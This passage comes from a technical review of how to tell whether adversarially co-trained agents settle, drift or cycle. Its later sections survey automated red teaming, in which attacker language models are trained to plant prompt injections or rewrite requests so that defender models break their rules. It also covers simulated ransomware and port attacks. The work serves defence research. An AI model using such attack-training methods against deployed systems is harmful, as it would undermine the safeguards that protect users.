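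Lower bounds are more useful when compared across a run. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained an agent for Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits, and then trained exploiters against a series of its saved versions. In the three-player game, the exploiters' average reward fell from about 1.0 per round against a very early version to about 0.25 against later ones. The maximum was 2. Every version faced the same kind of exploiter with the same training budget, so the fall is good evidence of progress. A larger exploiter network did no better, so 0.25 is less likely to reflect a weak exploiter, though a different method might still earn more. The agent learned by self-play with a single network, so the result doesn't show that two independent learners would improve the same way.

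Learners that circle at a constant distance would produce a flat series of exploiter results. Testing each exploiter against versions of its opponent that it didn't train on can reveal the circling. In matching pennies, an exploiter trained when Odd favours heads always plays heads. If the players circle at distance 0.8 with a step size of 0.1, this exploiter's payoff against later versions of Odd swings from +0.8 to −0.8 and back every 63 rounds.

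### Cross-play between saved versions

A cross-play matrix extends this idea to every saved version. Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced an early form in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995), where they tested the best individual of each generation against the best opponents from earlier generations.

The next two tables give made-up win rates in a symmetric game, where both players have the same options. Each row shows how often one version of the agent beats the version in each column. In the first table, the agent improves steadily.

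| | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 35% |
| V2 | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| V3 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| V4 | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% |

In the second, the agent mostly plays rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again.

| | V1 (rock) | V2 (paper) | V3 (scissors) | V4 (rock) | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
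| V2 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 57.5% |
| V3 | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 42.5% |
| V4 | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

V4 is no better than V1, even though V2, V3 and V4 each beat the version just before them 80% of the time. A developer who tested only against the previous version would see what looked like three large improvements in a row.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proves that every such game is the sum of a transitive part, in which each agent has a fixed strength, and a cyclic part, in which every agent's wins and losses cancel out. Subtracting 50 points from every entry and then averaging row i gives rᵢ. The transitive part of the entry for i against j is rᵢ − rⱼ, and the cyclic part is the remainder.

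In the first table, the row averages after the subtraction are −15, −5, 5 and 15. The transitive part of V4 against V1 is 15 − (−15) = 30, which equals the full entry, as it does for every other pair. In the second table, the averages are 0, 7.5, −7.5 and 0. V3 beats V2 by 30 points, but the transitive part is −15, so the cyclic part is 45. The cyclic part accounts for 90% of the sum of the squared entries for all six pairs.

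An Elo rating can't represent the cyclic part, because it gives each agent one number and predicts results from the difference between their numbers. Elo fitted to the second table puts V2 about 106 points above V3 and predicts that V2 will win 65% of their games, but V2 wins 20%. V2 gets the top rating only because the table contains two versions that play rock, so saving versions at different moments would change the ranking.

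Counting victories has a similar problem. As Stanley and Miikkulainen (2011) note in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, an agent that beats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that beats 498, even if the second agent beats the first. They instead keep a list of dominant versions, which a new version joins only if it beats every version already on it. All four versions in the first table join the list, but in the second table it stops at V2, because V3 loses to V1 and V4 only ties with V1. Building the list takes far fewer games than filling in a full matrix, but the list can stop growing in either a cycle or a standstill.

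With too few games per pair, noise can look like a cycle. With 30 games, an entry near 50% has a standard error of 9 percentage points. In the steady example, this noise alone would make the cyclic part about 9% of the total on average. Playing the whole matrix twice helps, because a real cyclic part will look similar both times.

*JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) counts cycles of three agents directly. It builds a matrix with a 1 wherever one agent beats another and a 0 elsewhere, then cubes it. The diagonal entries then add up to three times the number of cycles. Because this method counts even a 51% win rate as a win, three equally strong agents form a cycle by chance a quarter of the time. The paper reports a cycle among three successive versions of an AlphaZero-style agent for Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. Each pair played at least 100 games.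 With 100 games, 54% is less than one standard error from even, so the evidence for that link in the cycle is weak.

A cyclic matrix also doesn't prove that training is cycling. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) separates cycles in the game from cycles in the search for better strategies, and finds that cycles in the game have no clear effect on progress. A run may pass through rock, paper and scissors once and then settle on an even mix. Evidence of cycling in training must therefore include the order of the versions and show that the same results recur.

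### Attackers, defenders and larger matrices

Balduzzi and colleagues' method covers only symmetric games, so it doesn't apply directly to an attacker and a defender. One can make such a game symmetric by treating the attacker and defender saved at the same moment as one team. If u(a, d) is the attacker's payoff, team i's margin over team j is

u(aᵢ, dⱼ) − u(aⱼ, dᵢ).

When gradient players circle the equilibrium of matching pennies at distance R, team i's margin is R² sin(2πk/P), where team i is k rounds newer than its opponent and a full cycle takes P rounds. With R = 0.8 and P = 63, team i wins by 0.64 when it is 16 rounds newer and loses by 0.64 when it is 47 rounds newer. Balduzzi and colleagues call this payoff the disc game and use it as their example of a purely cyclic game. If both agents improved steadily, the margin would instead keep growing with k.

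Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) compared ways of choosing opponents in a ten-round form of rock-paper-scissors in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. For each method, they used a matrix of results from games between 100 saved versions of the agent. An agent that always played its latest copy learned to beat the version just before it, but alternately won and lost against older ones. An agent that practised against all its past versions beat most of them. One that practised against only the more recent half lost to versions just outside that half. Each matrix comes from a single run with 30 games per entry, so the broad patterns are more reliable than individual results.

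Filling in such a matrix for 100 versions requires playing 4,950 pairs. At 30 games each, that is 148,500 games, nearly 12 times the 12,800 in the training run. Saving only 20 versions reduces the number of pairs to 190, but the versions must be close enough together in time that no cycle can fit between one and the next.

Hernandez and colleagues also compared sets of versions by letting each side choose the best mixture from its set. By this measure, all the methods ended up about equal. The agent that cycled did well early because it had quickly produced separate versions that played rock, paper and scissors, and a mixture of those is close to equilibrium. A set of versions can therefore score well even though each version in it is easy to beat.

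A matrix includes only the strategies that a run has produced. Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an exploiter against KataGo and training KataGo against the exploiter for nine rounds. With enough search, the defenders usually beat exploiters from all earlier rounds, and the exploiters beat earlier defenders, so the matrix showed progress on both sides. But a new exploiter, trained separately with under 5% of the final defender's compute, won 81% of games against that defender when it examined 512 positions per move. The new exploiter won only 4% when the defender examined 4,096 positions, so the defence offered some protection. The earlier exploiters had all used variants of the ring attack, and the new one found another variant.

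### How the strategies move

Measuring the distance between saved policies takes less computation because it requires no games. The experimenter records each version's action probabilities in a fixed set of test situations, then plots the average difference between versions against the training time separating them. The distance between late versions goes to zero if the agents settle, keeps growing if they drift, and rises and falls if they cycle. On the circle of radius 0.8, two versions of the pair are 1.6 apart after half a turn and identical after a full turn.

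The comparison should use behaviour instead of network parameters, since very different parameters can produce the same behaviour. Small differences in behaviour over a long period can also mislead. One of Goll and colleagues' Q-learning runs seemed settled for about two million steps before it began to oscillate.

Plotting one agent's strategy against the other's shows the direction of movement. In matching pennies, a plot of y against x shows settling as an inward spiral and cycling as a loop. Larger games require a summary of each agent's strategy, such as how often it uses a particular tactic. Reducing many dimensions to two can create false loops or hide real ones, so it helps to try several summaries. Hernandez and colleagues compressed records of whole games into a two-dimensional map and plotted the typical position in each of 20 periods. The agent that played against its latest copy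 moved in loops. With 500 games per period, such a plot can't reliably show cycles shorter than about 1,000 games.

If only payoffs are available, a spectrum can help by showing the strength of cycles of different lengths. Suppose two players circle matching pennies at distance 0.8 and log 1,000 results of +1 or −1. The payoff cycle of about 31 rounds produces a peak more than 20 times the average noise level, while pure noise would produce a peak above 9 times that level in only one run in twenty. An autocorrelation plot is less sensitive here, because the correlation at a lag of 31 rounds is only about 0.05, inside the usual noise band of ±0.06.

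Since the payoff cycles twice per turn, a peak at 31 rounds corresponds to a turn of 63. At a distance of 0.1, the payoff cycle is 64 times smaller and would take millions of rounds to find. Spectra also require a fixed period. Each lap in Shapley's game takes about ten times as long as the one before, so the spectrum has no single peak, but the laps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic time scale. As with autocorrelations, the series must be unsmoothed.

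### Tests of the learning rule

With access to both agents' networks, one can check whether a resting point is stable. Let J be the Jacobian of both players' payoff gradients, as before, but with respect to the networks' parameters. Near a resting point, a simultaneous gradient step of size η multiplies a small deviation by 1 + ηλ for each eigenvalue λ of J. If λ = a ± ib, the deviation shrinks only when a is negative and

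η < −2a / (a² + b²).

Play makes a full turn around the equilibrium in about 2π/(ηb) updates, where η is the step size and b is the size of the imaginary part of λ. In matching pennies, consistent with the earlier results, play does not settle at any step size when λ = ±i. A penalty of strength 0.1 changes λ to −0.1 ± i, and play then settles for any η below about 0.198.

For networks with a million parameters in total, the Jacobian J has 10¹² entries, but a program can estimate its most important eigenvalues by multiplying J by vectors. Each product takes about as much compute as a few gradient evaluations. The most common mistake is to apply the eigenvalue test where the gradients aren't close to zero. The test also describes only small deviations under plain gradient steps, so for an optimiser with momentum it must use the Jacobian of that optimiser's update.

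Another test is to repeat a run with the same random seed after a tiny change to one parameter. If the distance between the runs shrinks, they are probably approaching the same resting point. If it stays about the same, they may be following neighbouring loops. Exponential growth is a sign of chaos, but it is weak evidence when agents sample their actions, because the tiny change may alter one sampled action and send two otherwise stable runs along different paths.

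Halving both agents' learning rates is often more informative. This test continues training from the same saved pair of agents at both the old and new rates, and runs the slower copy for twice as many rounds. The table uses examples from earlier sections.

| Cause of the movement | Example | Effect of halving the rate |
|---|---|---|
| The learners circle each other | η falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | a turn takes 126 rounds instead of 63, at about the same distance |
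| The step is too large | penalty of 0.1, η falls from 0.3 to 0.15 | the oscillation dies out |
| Noise around a stable point | rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 | typical distance falls from 0.23 to 0.16 |
| The game changes regularly | payoffs follow a daily pattern | the period stays at one day |

Halving both agents' learning rates doubles the length of a cycle, but halving only one makes it about 1.4 times as long, which can make the result hard to interpret. A schedule that reduces the learning rate almost to zero makes any run look settled, so the comparison should use rates at which the agents can still move.

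### A procedure for checking a run

1. Before training, choose the test situations and save both agents often. Log every raw result, the action probabilities and the learning rates.
2. Plot the distances between versions and the two agents' strategies against each other. If nothing moves, check that the learning rate hasn't become too small to allow movement.
3. Play a cross-play matrix of about 20 versions, with at least 100 games per pairing. For an attacker and a defender, combine them into teams first. Separate the transitive and cyclic parts, then repeat the matrix with new games.
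4. If the strategies are still moving, compute the spectrum of the raw series and continue the run with both learning rates halved. A cycle between the learners should take about twice as many rounds.
5. Compute the exact duality gap if the game is small enough. Otherwise, train exploiters against the last version of each agent and several earlier ones, with the same budget each time. Use at least two kinds of exploiter and start some from scratch.
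6. Repeat the run with several random seeds. Report settling near equilibrium only if the strategies stop moving at a useful learning rate and the gap is small. If exploiters merely fail, report that the strategies stopped moving and give the exploiters' training budget.
7. Report a cycle only if the strategies return to earlier ones more than once and the cross-play results repeat with them. Otherwise, describe the outcome as undecided and train for longer.

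## What has been observed when attackers and defenders are trained together?

Most work that trains attackers and defenders together uses language models or simulated computer networks. With language models, the attacker writes prompts meant to make the defender break its rules, a practice called automated red teaming. Most of the evidence comes from learning curves and tests of the final agents. The two sides' rewards are rarely exact opposites, so the guarantees for zero-sum games don't directly apply.

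### One attacker and many defenders

OpenAI's GPT-Red, released in July 2026, is the largest published example. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text that another model reads. The paper calls the method self-play, although the attacker and the defenders are separate models.

The attacker earns reward for a valid, successful attack, and the defender earns reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both can lose in the same round if the attack fails and the defender gets its task wrong. The attacker isn't strictly an independent learner, because it can test other attacks on the defender before submitting one, and it sometimes sees the defender's whole response.

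In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered. Wallace and colleagues matched the dips to times when the defender had learned to resist the current kind of attack, after which the attacker switched to another. They also found that more complex attacks appeared only later in training. The dips alone would fit equally well with a cycle in which old attacks return once the defender has forgotten them.

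Testing saved attackers against saved defenders gives better evidence. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. In a closed cycle, attackers would instead get better, then worse, then better again against any one saved defender. The defender also seems to have improved, since its robustness to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily.

The comparison can miss rotation in the attacker's first choice. Because the attacker can test several attacks before it chooses one, a later version might beat every defender simply by knowing more attacks, even if its first choice keeps rotating. The comparison also leaves out strategies that the run never produced, so a new attacker trained against the frozen final defender might still beat it, as a new exploiter did with KataGo. If the attacker was still improving against all defenders, the pair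 had not settled.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged it to look for each one's weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others. This test shows that varied opponents lead to varied attacks, but because the nine defenders were frozen, it doesn't show whether a population steadies training when both sides learn.

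It is also unclear how much the defenders learned in the final, large run. The abstract calls them "simultaneously-trained", but the account of that run describes a suite of past models up to GPT-5.5. GPT-Red's success rate against a series of OpenAI models fell from each model to the next and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. That is clear progress against one attacker, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

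### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, a method first released in 2025 in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, and the defender answers it. If the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, it loses exactly what the attacker gains. But both roles also earn reward for correct formatting, and the attacker earns extra for preserving the original request's intent, so only the core of the game is zero-sum.

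Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% under Self-RedTeam. Self-play without a private reasoning step produced the least diverse attacks, so training against a defender that also learns can't fully explain the difference.

Four standard models also became safer, with average relative improvements of 33% to 45% across nine measures of refusing harmful requests. On the largest, with 14 billion parameters, the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% for a defender trained on fixed attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks had better training curves, because it quickly became almost perfect against those attacks.

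During self-play, the defender started out weak and improved until nearly all its answers were harmless, while the attacker's success declined. These results are averages over three runs of 200 steps each, during which the learning rate fell to about a third of its initial value. They support convergence of payoffs, at least for that short period.

Liu and colleagues also prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. A judge scores each answer −1 if it is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, and a refusal always counts as safe. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair would not be at equilibrium. The result covers even prompts that the attacker never uses, because the attacker could switch to them.

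The proof assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. Suppose the defender can earn at most 0 on prompt A, while on prompt B it earns 1 for a helpful answer and −1 for an unsafe one. Suppose also that the attacker always sends A, and that the defender would answer B helpfully half the time and unsafely the other half. B would then also earn the defender 0 on average, so neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This is an equilibrium, even though the defender would sometimes answer B unsafely.

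Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. A safe defender isn't evidence of an equilibrium either, since a model that refuses every request is safe without any training against an attacker. Sharing one policy between the two roles adds a complication, because any update to one role also changes the other.

### Separate models that take turns

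In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (June 2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained separate attacker and defender models, updating one for ten steps while the other stayed fixed. They report that both models' rewards fluctuated, then levelled off after about 500 steps. The two models have opposed rewards for attack success, but the attacker is also rewarded for coherent, relevant prompts, and the defender for helpful answers to harmless requests.

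Taking turns is unlikely to explain the levelling off by itself. In matching pennies, ten gradient steps against a fixed opponent have the same effect as one step ten times as large. As long as that larger step is below 2, the players' strategies still move in a closed loop.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ten-step turns with one-step turns over three random seeds. Attack success on four benchmarks was 0 to 5 percentage points lower with the longer turns, which is no more than the variation between seeds. The runs ended after 300 steps, and rewards in the main run took longer than that to level off, so the comparison can't show whether turn length affects settling. The researchers call all the variants stable, but their evidence is that the defender stayed helpful, which is different from training settling.

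Starting joint training with an already strong attacker seemed to matter more. When both sides started from scratch, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering new ones. On one benchmark, average attack success against the final defender was 32% without the attacker's head start and 22% with it, though results varied widely between seeds.

The attacks also became less varied during training. An entropy bonus helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another technique kept the randomness of individual word choices stable, but the attacker's dominant strategy didn't change. A language model can vary its wording and still use the same strategy every time, so random wording isn't the same as a mixed strategy.

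Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced this narrowing in three runs, each with 12 rounds of two attacker updates and one defender update. Tava measured the spread of the attacks written for the same request, using numerical representations of their text. By the end, the spread had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value. Meanwhile, the attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first few updates to about 40% in the last few. The spread didn't fall steadily, and in one run it recovered from 66% to 83% before falling again. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which may make the final estimates look more certain than they are.

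*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compared three versions of the training in a follow-up experiment. The table gives the spread as a fraction of its starting value.

| Version | After 12 attacker updates | After 24 attacker updates |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| The defender is frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Both learn, with the attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.71 |

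A learning defender seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. Even the delay is uncertain, because Tava ran each version only once. The first two versions had identical settings until the defender's first update, after two attacker updates, but their spreads already differed by then (0.92 and 1.07).

In these runs, one side seems to pull ahead, rather than the two sides repeatedly adapting to each other. In each round, the attacker took up to 128 optimisation steps and the defender about 12. The attacker therefore faced an almost fixed opponent, and a best response to a fixed opponent doesn't need any variety.

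### Separate models that learn at once

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) present AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender concurrently as separate models. They argue against sharing parameters because a model that can write harmful attacks is itself unsafe as a defender. They also argue against exactly opposed rewards, because an attacker that gained from every bad answer could win by making the defender produce gibberish. In AdvGame, the attacker gains only when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

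Training penalizes both models for moving away from a reference policy, here the model they started from. Paulus and colleagues argue that, with this penalty, the game has a unique equilibrium if each policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt. The defender reads the prompt before it answers, so its best answer doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The attacker's best policy then follows from those answers. In matching pennies, by contrast, each player chooses without seeing the other's move.

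However, this argument assumes that the defender's best policy can depend on the original request, when the actual defender sees only the attacker's version. If the attacker can turn a harmful and a harmless request into the same prompt, the best answer depends on how often the prompt comes from each. The two sides could then cycle, as players can in matching pennies. In any case, two neural networks may not find an equilibrium even if it is unique.

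### What network simulations can establish

The agents in network simulations are closer to the independent learners of earlier sections. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, trained a ransomware attacker and a defender on a simulated network of 50 machines. Each side learned with its own copy of PPO, because a shared method would have revealed one agent's hidden information to the other. Before deductions for their actions, the winner of a game gets 5,000 and the loser loses at most 100, so the game is far from zero-sum.

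In one setting, the attacker could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours. It learned to attack within 500 epochs, the defender adapted, and both rewards levelled off around epoch 3,000. At best, the published curves show that payoffs converged. The listed training length is 3,500 epochs, which leaves at most 500 epochs after the rewards levelled off, too few to rule out a slow cycle. The curves are also smoothed, which could hide a fast cycle.

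In the other setting, the attacker could see everything the defender saw. The defender's reward fell and then settled at a low level, which Galinkin and colleagues describe as a local optimum. When they extended training to as many as 10,000 epochs, the defenders did even worse in evaluation, so the policy was still changing after the reward had levelled off.

The tests against other attackers are more informative. The defender trained against the less informed attacker did better on average across three opponents, including a scripted attacker that neither defender had trained against. This compares the two final policies, but it can't show whether either training run had cycled.

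Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, simulated attacks on the ports of a single machine. Both agents used deep Q-networks, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. The researchers describe the game as zero-sum, but the rewards they list don't sum to zero. For example, closing a port lowers the defender's reward by 40 and gives the attacker nothing.

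Rewards were volatile early in training and became smoother over 50,000 episodes, which Shahid and colleagues interpret as growing stability. But much of the early volatility would have faded simply because the agents came to act less randomly. Both began with entirely random actions and reduced the random share to 5% on a fixed schedule, which at the stated rates took about 300 episodes for the defender and about 600 for the attacker.

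The attacker also almost never won in the standard configuration, so it had few successes to learn from. A flat curve may only mean that one side had stopped learning. The plots are hard to compare because the defender's return peaks near 60,000 in the early plot and averages 30 to 40 in the long one. Unless the plots use different scales, the defender lost more than 99.9% of its peak return, which would be hard to call stable.

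### What stabilises training?

The table summarises the set-ups and what the evidence supports. None of it establishes that the last iterate converged to an equilibrium.

| Study | Who learns | Are rewards opposed? | Evidence of settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | separate attacker and defenders | partly | none, since attackers kept improving |
| Liu and colleagues | one shared policy | only the core reward | payoffs levelled off |
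| Bullwinkel and colleagues | separate models, in turns | partly | payoffs levelled off |
| Tava | separate models, in turns | partly | none, since attacks narrowed as success rose |
| Paulus and colleagues | separate models, at once | no | a unique equilibrium in an idealised case |
| Galinkin and colleagues | separate agents, at once | no | payoffs levelled off |
| Shahid and colleagues | separate agents, at once | stated, but not in the listed rewards | payoffs became smoother |

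Opponent populations have the most support. The GPT-Red experiments support them, and population methods also did better than independent learners in the *Street Fighter II* study. Theory gives another reason to expect this, since training against a mixture of past opponents resembles fictitious play, whose average strategies converge in zero-sum games. Shahid and colleagues also recommend populations but leave testing them to future work.

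The evidence for taking turns is weaker. Taking turns prevents the outward drift in matching pennies, but the only direct comparison, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, was between long and short turns, and it found little difference. No study compared taking turns with updating simultaneously while keeping everything else the same.

All the co-trained language models whose updates are described in full were trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty should damp cycles, as described earlier, but neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Tava varied its strength, so it is hard to say how much it helps in practice. A weak penalty allows large jumps. In one of Tava's runs, the attacker's average divergence from its reference model was usually below 3 but reached 979 after a single update.

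AdvGame also generates its training data with exponential averages of both models, and Paulus and colleagues report that this makes training much more stable than using only the current models' output. The averaging of image generators described earlier, by contrast, didn't affect training. In matching pennies, averaging would make things worse, because if each player follows its payoff slope against an exponential average of the opponent's strategies, it reacts too late and the pair spirals outward, however fast the average updates. A strong enough penalty can offset this, so the averaging may work only in combination with the reference policy.

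Including harmless tasks in training prevents a defender from doing well by refusing everything, and half of Self-RedTeam's starting requests are harmless for this reason. For GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues mixed in ordinary training tasks to preserve the attacker's other abilities. Such additions can weaken the defence. When Liu and colleagues added examples of ordinary helpful answers to the training of their 14-billion-parameter model, its win rate on a general helpfulness test rose from 21% to 38%, but the success rate of one set of adversarial prompts also rose, from 27% to 37%.
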